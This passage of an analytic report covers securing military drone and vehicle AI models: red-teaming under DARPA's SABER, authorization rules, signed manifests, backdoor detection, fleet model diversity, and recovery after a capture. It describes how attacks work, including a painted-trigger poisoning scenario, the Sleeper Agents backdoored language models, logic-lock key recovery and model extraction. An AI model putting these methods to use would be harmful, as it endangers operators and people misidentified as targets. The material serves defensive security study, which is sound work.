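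A separate detector can flag inputs unlike anything in the training data. It works better against accidental anomalies than against attacks, which an enemy can adjust until they resemble that data. Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past all ten detection methods they examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal frames would also raise 18 false alarms a minute at 30 frames a second. The device therefore has to wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, and a brief deception can succeed before it does.

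A device that detects suspicious inputs can fall back to a safe mode. When RACER's software meets something unusual, such as an awkwardly parked vehicle or warning cones, it changes its speed and path to be more cautious, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*. That is sensible on an exercise range, but an enemy who learns of it could delay a supply convoy by placing a few dozen traffic cones along its route. A drone has fewer safe choices, since landing when its inputs are unreliable may let the attacker capture it. Flying back on inertial sensors is better if it has enough fuel and has not drifted too far. GovAI advises the US military to keep training large numbers of human drone pilots because models are still brittle.

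### SABER: attacking complete systems

DARPA is addressing the lack of field evidence through a 24-month programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model", when an enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors and the data links.

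DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the solicitation sent to contractors, sets the rules for the red-team exercises. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments. The team can use physical objects, hacking, electronic warfare and poisoned training data, but it gets no passwords or model weights in advance. It must also attack through the AI, so taking over the steering directly doesn't count.

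DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team will need to consider several sensors, in reply to contractors who asked whether defeating one would be enough. The contractors' question listed colour cameras and lidar for the ground vehicle, RACER, and colour and thermal cameras for the drone. The results could therefore show how much sensor cross-checking helps against an attacker trying to defeat it.

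DARPA scores the attackers with the formula

score = 1 / (*θ*P × *P* + *θ*T × *T* + *θ*C × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack as a fraction of its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack scaled to between 0 and 1, and each *θ* is a weight. DARPA wants the score to rise 40% above the first month's by the ninth. A team can meet that target without doing more damage. With all weights at 1, an attack with *P* = 0.6, *T* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.3 scores 1/1.4, or 0.71. If the team halves the time and cost but does the same damage, the score rises 40%, to 1/1.0. Cheap, fast attacks matter in war, but a buyer who wants to know how badly a vehicle can fail needs *P* on its own.

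The programme is now under way. BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin dated 1 February 2026, and SAM Daily's page of the same title (2026) lists a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems with the same date. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the schedule runs from the February awards, the ground exercise should last until about February 2027 and the drone exercise until about November 2027.

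DARPA doesn't appear to have published any findings. It expected some of the work to be classified up to SECRET, so the success rates that buyers most need may never become public.

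## Approving, delivering and updating models in the field

An enemy who can influence a model before the army signs it can compromise a drone without capturing or jamming it, because the army will install the model itself. The reconnaissance drone in the earlier example gets a new vehicle-recognition model about every two months. Each one starts as a public model, which the army fine-tunes on its own imagery, tests, approves, signs and carries to units that may be out of contact. Someone can interfere at any of these steps, but a signature only exposes changes made after signing.

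### Where the model comes from

The army needs a record of who trained the public model, which exact file it downloaded and where the fine-tuning images came from. In its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, DoD (2025) lists poisoned datasets and compromised commercial products among the risks of acquiring AI. DoD asks teams to file information about a model's source and training background with their other security evidence.

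Poisoning means adding examples to the training data so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a backdoor in language models with only 250 documents, and about the same number worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Their backdoor just made the models produce gibberish, so the result is weaker evidence about subtler sabotage. An army cannot read every document used to train a public language model, but it can check its own fine-tuning images, which are far fewer.

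The model file can also be dangerous to open, because some common formats can hold program code that runs when an application loads the file. Security specialists call hiding malicious code this way a model serialization attack. The army can open the download on an isolated machine and convert it to a format that holds only numbers before anyone tests the model on an operational network.

### Authorization to operate

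Every DoD system needs an authorization to operate (ATO), a senior official's formal decision to accept the risk of running it. The hardware and software that host an AI model need an ATO, but the model itself needs only a cybersecurity assessment, which goes into the host's file. If DoD approved a drone's computer only as a component of a larger system, the model's evidence goes with the computer's own assessment. Weapons that use AI go through the full authorization process and must also follow DoD's directive on autonomous weapons.

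This arrangement suits a two-month cycle because adding a model to an approved system usually doesn't require a new ATO. The authorizing official can still demand one, and should if the risk has changed. Officials can approve a system with a known flaw if they document a plan to deal with it. With a written justification, they may also accept a system that nobody monitors, which could matter for a drone that spends days out of contact.

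DoD sets no single standard for how much evidence is enough. It also states that authorizing officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance figures should inform their decision. Backdoors are hard to handle under this division of responsibility because they are security attacks that show up only as wrong answers. Neither a scan for known software flaws nor an accuracy test on ordinary images will find one. DoD does call for testing in realistic contested conditions, which gives testers a somewhat better chance of detecting a backdoor.

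### Federal rules in late 2026

DoD describes its guide as best practice and lets each component choose what to apply, though the ATO is compulsory. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a newer instruction issued under the department's current name, the Department of War (DoW), is binding. It requires components to protect as critical infrastructure the automated systems that build and deliver software. This matters for models too, because anyone who controls the build system can alter a model file just before the release office signs it.

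*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that components must also check each AI capability against performance benchmarks before deployment and throughout its operation. When a drone is out of contact, the checks during operation have to run on board or wait until it lands.

Section 1512 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires a department-wide policy on AI security (reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy must cover threats including model tampering, model extraction, serialization attacks and supply-chain attacks. DoD must also review its own practices and report to Congress, including on any unauthorized AI in use.

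The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for contractors that covers model weights, source code, training data and the software used to evaluate a model. DoD must then write the framework's requirements into contracts. Congress wants the framework to extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks contractors' cyber defences. But DoD suspended the second phase of that certification on 13 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reports that a task force is reviewing the whole scheme. Contractors therefore don't know what the new AI rules will build on.

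The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. A control overlay selects and adapts the controls that suit one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays for AI, including one for predictive AI that would fit a vehicle-recognition model. NIST lets organizations use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

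The project's title changed in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". DoD's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November (Soldier Systems, *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Anyone searching for the current rules now has to use both terms.

| Rule | Force | Status in early December 2026 |
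|---|---|---|
| DoD's tailoring guide | Advice, with references to binding policy | Version 2, dated July 2025 |
| DoD's software instruction | Binding, but exempts research and prototypes until they enter acquisition or operational use | In effect since 8 September 2026 |
| Section 1512 policy | Required by law | Due 16 June 2026; DoD does not appear to have published it |
| Section 1512 report | Required by law | Due 31 August 2026; no public version has appeared |
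| Section 1513 framework | Required by law, then through contracts | No deadline for the framework itself |
| NIST's AI overlays | Voluntary | The newest text listed is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI |

Civilian agencies have a separate route through the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government and has issued AI contract terms that agencies can use immediately (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). More may follow for DoD, as a fiscal 2027 draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models faster.

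### Why signing the weights is not enough

Suppose the release office signs only the weights. The drone also needs a list that turns the model's numbered answers into words, such as 0 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 2 for "ambulance". If malware swaps "tank" and "ambulance" in that list, the drone reports tanks as ambulances, and the signature on the weights stays valid. Malware could also raise the confidence threshold for reporting a detection from its normal 60% to 99.9%, so that the drone would report almost nothing.

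Oesch and colleagues recommend giving each device an approved manifest, a list of everything that affects the model's answers. The release office signs the manifest, which contains the hash of each file.

| Manifest entry | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model | Someone substitutes different weights |
| Preprocessing | The model receives images with red and blue exchanged, or with the edges missing |
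| Runtime, the program that runs the model | The device uses a version with a known flaw |
| Accelerator settings | The chip rounds numbers more coarsely than it did in testing |
| Permitted versions | Someone reinstalls an old model that the enemy has learned to fool |

Labels and thresholds belong in the manifest too.

Signing every file separately would still let someone combine the files in untested ways. A drone with four signed parts and three valid versions of each has 81 possible combinations, and the testers may have tried only three. A single signature over the whole manifest limits the drone to combinations that the office has approved.

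The drawback is that any change needs a new manifest. DoD asks teams to retest a model after administrators patch the software it runs on, in case the patch changes how the model behaves. A small security patch to a graphics driver can therefore mean repeating target-recognition tests. If the office skips them, it signs an untested combination of model and software.

The program that checks the manifest also needs protection. Oesch and colleagues point out that a hash reported by an untrusted application proves little.

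### Crossing between classified networks

The army downloads its public model from the internet and fine-tunes it on a secret network. The file therefore has to cross between networks at least once, through a cross-domain solution, which is a controlled gateway between networks of different classification. DoW CIO, which runs the department's information technology, lists a separate instruction for such transfers.

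Moving a file up to the secret network is easier than moving one down. A data diode, hardware that carries data only one way, lets the model in and leaves malware no path to send secrets back out. The gateway can also scan the file and check its signature.

Moving the finished model down is harder because a gateway can't check four gigabytes of weights for secrets field by field, as it can a short position report. Yet the weights may reveal something about the training images, as membership inference shows. The army should therefore treat a model trained on secret images as secret, and protect the drone accordingly, unless someone with the authority to declassify the model decides otherwise. Fine-tuning on unclassified images avoids the problem but may produce a less capable model.

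A gateway that repackages a file changes its hash, so the release office's signature no longer matches. The gateway can pass the file through untouched, or it can sign the new version itself. If it signs, every drone has to trust the gateway as well as the release office, which gives an attacker a second target.

The last stage of delivery may depend on a slow radio link. At 9.6 kilobits per second, sending the small LoRA add-on from the earlier example at 16 bits per weight would take about 15 minutes, while sending the whole model would take weeks. When only the add-on is sent, the manifest has to list both it and the base model, because the army tested them together.

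Once the package arrives, the drone can store the new model beside the old one, check the manifest and test the new model on a few images with known answers before switching over. If the link fails halfway or either check fails, the drone still has the old model.

### A backdoor with a valid signature

Suppose an enemy slips a few hundred altered pictures into the fine-tuning images. Each shows a tank with a large white diamond on its turret and the label "civilian truck". The model learns to recognise ordinary tanks, but also learns to label anything with a diamond as a truck. None of the thousands of test images contains a diamond, so the model scores well and the army approves and signs it. Secure boot, the manifest and attestation confirm that each drone is running the approved model, but that model will label the enemy's tanks as civilian trucks when the enemy paints diamonds on them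 for an attack.

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a model chooses the weakness, whereas an adversarial patch has to exploit weaknesses the model already has. The attacker can therefore choose a trigger large and simple enough to work at a distance where a fine printed pattern would blur.

Because provenance checks accept such a model, Oesch and colleagues consider behavioural testing the main way to detect it. They suggest canaries, which are test inputs with known correct answers. The army would send these to a device from time to time and investigate any wrong answers.

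Canaries work well against ordinary faults. If a damaged model gets an extra 2% of images wrong, the chance that none of 200 varied canaries reveals the fault is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. But a backdoored model will pass any number of canaries if none of them contains the trigger.

Testers can't realistically try every possible backdoor trigger. Even a black-and-white square of four by four pixels has 65,536 possible patterns and can sit in 48,841 positions on a 224-by-224-pixel image, which makes about 3.2 billion combinations. At 30 images a second, testing them all on a single picture would take more than three years. Many backdoors respond to their trigger in several positions, which reduces the number of tests needed, but colour and larger shapes add far more possibilities.

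A compromised device may also recognise the canaries and answer them correctly, especially if the army reuses the same images or sends them through a test port. A captor who has extracted the model can also find out its correct answers. A crew can make the test harder to recognise by flying the drone over real vehicles parked on a range. This also checks the camera and preprocessing, but it won't reveal an unknown diamond.

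#### Looking inside the model

Testers who have a model's weights can search for a backdoor directly. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to develop methods for doing this. Teams received collections of models and had to identify which ones contained planted backdoors.

The TrojAI programme's final report, from 2026, describes two main approaches to detecting backdoors. In weight analysis, a detector learns the statistical differences between clean and backdoored models. It needs many examples of both that resemble the model under test, and an army that has downloaded a single unfamiliar model may not have them. In trigger inversion, a program searches for a small change that pushes many images towards the same wrong answer. The TrojAI teams also found "natural" trojans, patterns that act like triggers in models nobody had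 tampered with, so a detector may find a real weakness that nobody planted.

Language models can contain more elaborate hidden triggers. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Later that year, Anthropic researchers used the models' internal activity to tell almost perfectly whether the backdoor had been triggered. However, they already knew that their colleagues had put backdoors in these models.

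In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that needs less prior knowledge. Backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner extracts fragments of these from a model and uses them to reconstruct likely triggers. It works best when a trigger produces a fixed output, so a backdoor that made a model slightly worse at judging threats would be harder to detect.

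A detector's false alarms are also a problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoors but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. For every 1,000 models screened, the army will then investigate about 50 clean ones and about one with a backdoor. The detector is still useful for choosing which models to examine closely, but a flag alone is weak evidence of sabotage.

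The army can also keep checking a model after deployment. When a drone lands, the crew can run its recorded images through a second model that comes from a different source and was trained on different data. If the drone's model reported a truck and the second model reports a tank with a diamond on it, someone should look at the picture. This check adds no weight to the drone and uses none of its power, but the first attack may already have succeeded by the time the crew runs it.

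### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Fear of a hidden backdoor is one reason some US politicians oppose Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of these models. They compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress warned about that equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that a model is even harder to trace, because anyone can download it, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product.

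Their concerns include dependence on Chinese suppliers, the copying of American models' abilities and the free release of powerful hacking tools, none of which is a backdoor. The report comes closer to describing one when it finds that Chinese models' behaviour can "differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The same is true of any model whose training an army did not control. This is a good reason for more testing, but it isn't evidence that someone has found a trigger. The report has a classified annex, so the public can't judge all the evidence behind it.

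Strong evidence of a deliberate backdoor would be a trigger that other testers can reproduce, preferably with some sign that the developer planted it. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found weaker evidence in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The model wrote code with serious flaws about 19% of the time in ordinary tests and about 27% of the time when the prompt placed the customer in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of political training rather than a planned attack. Whatever the cause, a buyer would want to avoid a model that writes worse code for some customers.

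The chairmen accept that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, customizable and competitive with leading American systems. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists their three examples: Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. An army that downloads the weights can run them without any connection to China, and the developer can't switch them off. But an offline model can still respond to a painted diamond, and a mistake in target recognition can kill people.

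American law bans only some of these models from DoD. Section 1532 of the same defence act (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*) gave the department 30 days to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or by the investment firm High Flyer and its affiliates. Contractors can't use it on DoD work either. For other Chinese developers, the act only required the defence secretary to consider a ban. The secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, operations and mission-critical functions. The ban extends to any "successor" AI from the named developers, but the act doesn't define the word or address DeepSeek models that an American contractor has fine-tuned and renamed.

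American alternatives with downloadable weights include Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. The Allen Institute also publishes OLMo's training data, which makes the models' origin easier to check. The chairmen nevertheless conclude that no American open-weight model offers the price and performance the market demands. Congress is considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

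The choice of base model is easier for the reconnaissance drone, because a vehicle-recognition model with a few million weights doesn't need to be built on a leading language model. An army can train one from images it has checked. The case for a Chinese base model is stronger for a field server that has to summarise reports or plan routes. An American model on that server would still need backdoor tests, because an attacker can poison public data that an American company later collects.

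### Late patches and hurried ones

A sound model can still run on software with a dangerous flaw, and AI has made such flaws easier to exploit. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found in September 2026 that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete, working exploits without human help. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

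Publishing a patch can increase the risk to devices that haven't received it, because an attacker can compare the old and new software to work out the flaw. If that takes two days and a drone receives the patch 30 days after its release, the drone is exposed for 28 days. Owners may also have to wait for the supplier to release a patch, as owners of Nvidia's Thor modules did after ONEKEY published a flaw in Jetson.

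Rushing updates is also risky. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start properly and needed manual repair. Computers that were offline during those 78 minutes were not affected. A similar fault in a drone fleet could ground aircraft when units need them, at remote sites with no technician.

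Releasing an update in stages limits the damage a faulty one can do. If a fault affects half of all drones, trying the update on five of them has a 97% chance of revealing it. If the fault affects one drone in 20, the chance falls to 23%, and the army would need to try the update on about 60 drones for a 95% chance of finding it. The army should wait to raise the hardware version counter until the new software has flown several sorties, because the drone can't return to the old version once the counter goes up.

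Some flaws need to be patched sooner than others. An attacker may be able to reach a flaw in a drone's radio software from several kilometres away, so the patch should go out quickly, even by courier. A flaw that can only be exploited through a cable connection is less urgent while the drone is in friendly hands. The unit can sometimes switch off the affected feature until a tested fix is available.

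#### Faster updates for undersea drones

The Navy's Project AMMO shows that much of the delay in updating a model can occur before the update is sent to the field. AMMO updates the models that undersea drones use to recognise objects such as mines. The Navy ran it with the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for DoD, and used commercial tools to label new sonar data, retrain a model, test it and prepare it for the drone's small computer. The time needed for an update fell from about six months to days.

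Those times cover only model preparation. An underwater drone can't download four gigabytes, so if it is two weeks from recovery, a model that takes five days to prepare will still wait more than a week. The improvement is greatest for a drone that returns to its ship after each mission.

Retraining on new field data also gives an enemy a chance to corrupt the model. An enemy who expects the Navy to collect sonar images in a certain channel can leave misleading objects there and hope that images of them enter the training set with the wrong labels. Faster retraining leaves less time to notice these errors. The Navy could set unusual new images aside for a person to examine and send out the update without them.

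### Withdrawing a model

The army will eventually have to stop using a model, perhaps because testers have found a backdoor or the enemy has learned to fool it. A connected drone can receive a signed notice and switch to an approved alternative. The notice won't reach a disconnected drone, so the army can put an expiry date in the manifest. Choosing that date involves the same compromise as choosing a credential's lifetime. To make the compromise less severe, the drone could keep using an expired model for navigation and obstacle detection but not for picking targets.

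When a team retires a model and deletes its weights from the drone, DoD's guide also calls for disposing of the model's data, test results, containers (the packages in which teams install software) and related web applications. The test results need particular care because a list of images that the old model got wrong could help an enemy fool its replacement.

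## Limiting the damage to the rest of the fleet

Replacing a model takes time, and until every drone has the new one, an enemy who has captured a single drone can use its contents against the others. Since a determined captor will probably extract something, Oesch and colleagues advise designers to make whatever is extracted less useful. Its usefulness depends mostly on how much the captured drone has in common with the rest of the fleet.

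Suppose an army has 500 reconnaissance drones and loses one. The table compares three ways of setting up the fleet.

| | One key and one model for all | Separate keys, one model | Separate keys, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of drones captured later | The stolen key opens it at once | The captor has to start again on each drone | The captor has to start again on each drone |
| Posing as a drone | The captor can pose as any of the 500 | Only as the captured drone | Only as the captured drone |
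| Shutting out the captured drone | The army must replace the key on the other 499 | The army revokes one credential | The army revokes one credential |
| A deceptive image built on the stolen model | Fools the other 499 | Fools the other 499 | Fools some of the other 499 |
| A flaw in the shared software | Affects every drone | Affects every drone | Affects every drone |

Separate keys should come first, because they bring a large benefit and a factory can generate a random key for each drone in a fraction of a second. They don't help against the deceptive image, since identical models produce the same output for the same picture. Using different models can help there, but Oesch and colleagues warn that it can't make up for a shared key or a firmware bug that every drone has.

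### Why attacks carry over to different models

Separately trained models often fall for the same deceptive image, which researchers call transfer. The simple image model described earlier shows how this can happen. By matching each change to the sign of its weight, an attacker got about 388 times the effect of random noise. Suppose a second model's weights have the same sizes, but only 75% of them have the same signs. Three quarters of the changes then move the second model's total in the direction the attacker wants and the rest move it the other way, so the net effect is half as large, which is still about 194 times that of random noise.

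Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2015 that attacks transfer because they line up with a model's weights. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that later work found this explanation did not hold for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It also cites evidence that attacks on similar architectures resemble one another, which is a risk for a fleet whose models all have the same design.

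Transfer is common but hard to predict. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Katzir and Elovici that it is nearly impossible to tell reliably whether a particular image will fool an unseen model. An enemy who would lose a tank if its disguise failed might not want to rely on transfer. But if all the drones share one model, the enemy can test the disguise on the captured drone first.

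*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that when models are trained to resist adversarial attacks, attack images produced using one are especially likely to fool another. Such training may still be worthwhile, but giving it to every drone won't necessarily make a captured one less useful to the enemy.

### Giving every drone its own model

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach on traffic-sign models. With separately trained copies, images made to fool one copy also fooled another 6.5% of the time under one type of attack. With copies made by rewriting a single trained model in different ways, the rate was 0.5%. The rewriting adds false weak spots, different in each copy, that draw the attacker's search away from the weaknesses all the copies share. But the attacker in these tests could only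 query a copy. Someone who captures a device and can read the program might remove the added part and search the original model.

Two studies from October 2026, by largely the same team, assume that the attacker has one device's complete model. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes VeilNN, a system that makes a different version of the model for each device without retraining. VeilNN inserts groups of extra neurons whose effects cancel out, then slightly alters the weights. It also splits, adds and merges layers, so the versions differ in structure too.

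*Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) describes BMO, which leaves the model's structure unchanged. It treats the weights leading into a neuron as an arrow, keeps the arrow's length and randomly changes its direction. As an exaggerated example, a neuron with weights 3 and 4 might end up with 4 and 3. The length is still 5, but the neuron now responds to a different pattern. The idea is that length matters more for ordinary accuracy, while direction shapes the boundaries between categories, which attackers exploit.

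| | VeilNN | BMO |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a successful attack | Any wrong answer | The wrong answer the attacker chose |
| Attacks that failed on other devices, on average | 49.19% | 68.68% |
| Attacks that failed when the attacker had the original model | About 20% | At most 45.99% |
| Loss of accuracy on ordinary images | About 3.3% | About 1.1% |

BMO's results look better than VeilNN's, but the two studies counted successful attacks differently. Suppose an enemy disguises a tank so that the model will call it an ambulance, and the model calls it a bus. VeilNN would count that attack as successful, but BMO would not, because the model didn't choose the label the enemy wanted. An enemy who only wants to hide the tank would be satisfied with the bus, so VeilNN's stricter measure fits that case better.

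BMO's results also vary widely around their average. In a further test against a stronger attack, between 35% and 90% of attacks failed, depending on the model and the pictures. The highest figure came from handwritten digits. On ImageNet, whose photographs are closer to what a drone sees, the range was 39% to 62%. Both studies made small digital changes to test pictures, so they are weak evidence about physical deception such as a painted truck or a plywood decoy.

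At one VeilNN setting, attacks built on one captured device succeeded on others 45.51% of the time. At that rate, a deceptive image would fool an average of about 227 of the army's other 499 drones, instead of all of them. If the enemy also had the original model from which the army made the versions, the rate would rise to 80.03%, or about 399 drones, so the army should keep the original off every device in the field.

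Ordinary retraining provides some of the same protection. In the VeilNN tests, models retrained with different settings resisted 44% of the weakest attacks and 30% of the strongest, compared with 57% and 35% for VeilNN. Retraining 500 times would be expensive, but an army could afford to retrain a few versions.

Using different models helps most when several drones observe the same target. A disguise that hides a tank from one drone will probably hide it from another running the same model, but a drone running a different model has a reasonable chance of detecting it. Mixing models within a unit should therefore protect it better than giving each unit its own model.

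### More captures and more testing

Models with different weights can still share weaknesses. VeilNN and BMO both start from one trained model and are designed to preserve its outputs on normal images, so all 500 versions may well inherit any backdoor in that model.

The benefit probably also shrinks as the enemy captures more drones. BMO's random changes differ from copy to copy, but the original weights are the same. If an enemy averaged each weight across ten captured copies, the random part would shrink to about a third, and with 100 copies to about a tenth. The result would be close to the original model and a much better basis for attacks than a single copy. VeilNN's structural changes are meant to make averaging harder, because weights in different copies no longer line up.

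An enemy can also search for a single image that fools all the captured copies. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that the success rate against unseen models varies predictably with the number of models used to build the attack. *Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023) found that the success rate against the earlier rewriting method rose linearly with the number of pooled copies. Its improved method kept the rate to about 15% even with many copies, though again the attackers could only send queries.

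Oesch and colleagues want researchers to extract models from several devices and report how attack success on the remaining devices changes with the number captured. Neither of the October studies includes this result, and it is the one that an army losing drones every week most needs.

Every version also needs testing. Running 20,000 test images at 30 a second takes about 11 minutes, so one computer could check all 500 versions in under four days. Flying each version for a day would take 500 drone-days, and the army would have to repeat this with every new model. It could fly only a sample of the versions, but it might miss a bad one. Each version would also need its own signed manifest, which creates more chances for clerical mistakes.

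Using ten versions, each on 50 drones, would reduce the work. But one capture would fully expose 49 other drones, and ten random captures would give the enemy six or seven of the ten versions on average. Ten versions may suit a force that rarely loses a drone. For a fleet with heavy losses, automatically making a different version for each drone seems more promising, but the evidence is too limited for the army to rely on this as its main protection.

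### Models that work on only one device

Making the model useless on other hardware also reduces the value of a theft. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three methods: decrypting the weights only inside a TEE, tying them to a physical fingerprint of the chip, and building them permanently into its transistors. An army that retrains every two months could hardly use permanent weights, because each update would need new chips.

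The physical fingerprint comes from a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives a number from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. The device can recreate this number when needed, so it doesn't have to store a key. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) reviews 37 designs for doing this on ordinary hardware and finds that many supposedly software-only designs require changes to the chip at the design stage, which rules them out for boards an army already owns.

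Designers can also make a model's arithmetic depend on a secret key inside the chip. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) trained networks this way in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*. Each bit of the key determines whether one neuron reverses the sign of its sum before the ReLU step. Anyone may download the weights, but in their tests, accuracy fell by 73 to 80% when the model ran without the key.

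*Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered the whole key in all 12 tests without reading it from the chip. The attack needed the locked weights and a working device that returned its output scores.

Suppose one neuron calculates 2*a* − *b* and another calculates *a* + *b*. When *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the first sum is zero. The attacker raises *a* to 1.01 and lowers *b* to 1.99, which changes the first sum to 0.03 and leaves the second at 3. If the key keeps the first neuron's sign, the ReLU passes on 0.03 and the device's output changes slightly. If the key reverses the sign, the ReLU turns −0.03 into zero and the output stays the same. The attacker has learned one bit of the key and can move on to the next neuron.

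Larger networks also required some guessing and checking. Finding a 196-bit key on a vision transformer, a common type of image model, took less than two hours and 95,808 queries. A captured drone that processes 30 images a second could answer that many in 53 minutes.

The lock did little to protect the larger networks even before the attack. The vision transformer still scored at least 98% with random wrong keys, compared with 98.9% with the right key. A buyer should therefore ask how well the model it is buying works with a wrong key.

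#### Copying, recovering and imitating

Oesch and colleagues separate three outcomes that people often group together as model theft. If a captor only copies a locked file, it may not work on other hardware. A captor who recovers usable weights, by finding the key or measuring physical emissions, can run the model on any number of computers and calculate attacks on it exactly.

A captor can also copy the model without breaking the hardware binding, by training an imitation on the drone's answers. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that cloud services defend against this by watching for unusual queries, restricting access and making their answers less precise. A captured drone can still make its answers less precise by withholding its confidence scores. The imitation will be less exact than the original,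 but because attacks transfer between models, it may be good enough for designing a disguise.

### Finding out which drone leaked

A watermark is a hidden mark that helps an owner prove where a model came from. It can be a pattern in the weights or an unusual answer that the model gives to a secret input. A watermark shared by all 500 drones would show only that the model belonged to the army. To find out which drone a leaked model came from, the army needs a different mark, called a fingerprint, in each copy.

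If the army seizes an enemy computer running the army's own vehicle-recognition model, the model's fingerprint might match a drone lost in March that should have erased its keys. The army would then know that the erasure had failed and could check other drones for the same fault. If the fingerprint matched a drone still in service, the army would know to look for a spy or a break-in. *Adaptive Attractors* cites a method that gives each copy of a model unique properties, so that investigators can also trace a deceptive image to the copy used to make it.

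A fingerprint has to survive retraining and pruning (the removal of less important weights), as well as an enemy who compares several captured copies to find where they differ. If a test wrongly matches an innocent drone 0.1% of the time, checking 499 of them gives a 39% chance of at least one false match. Neither a watermark nor a fingerprint stops an enemy from using a stolen model in private.

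### Recovering after a capture

Recovery is easier if each drone had little authority to begin with. Oesch and colleagues recommend separate credentials and narrow permissions, and say that no field device should be able to sign releases for the fleet. Otherwise, capturing one drone could be as damaging as breaking into the release office.

After a capture, the army would need to:

1. Revoke the lost drone's credentials and tell the other devices.
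2. Replace every secret it shared with them, such as a group radio key.
3. Decide how soon to replace the model, and change any routes or tactics stored on the drone, because revocation cannot recall what the captor has copied.
4. Re-enrol any other devices the captor may have reached through it.

Giving each drone its own key makes it much easier to replace a shared radio key after a capture. If the army encrypted the new radio key with the old one, the captor could read it. With separate keys, the army can encrypt the new radio key individually for each of the 499 remaining drones. At 32 bytes each, these messages would take about 13 seconds to send over a 9.6-kilobit-per-second radio, not counting signatures and other overhead. Drones that are out of contact would need to get the new key later, perhaps by hand.

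Re-enrolment means treating a suspect device as new. A technician erases its storage, installs approved software from a trusted source, creates new keys and issues a new identity. This isn't enough if an enemy has read a permanent secret inside the chip, such as the one a Jetson uses to derive its TPM's identity. The enemy could then work out the new identity too, so the army should replace the computer. A drone recovered from enemy hands might also contain added hardware, so it is probably safer to use it on a training range than to return it to service.

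### When the suspect drone is healthy

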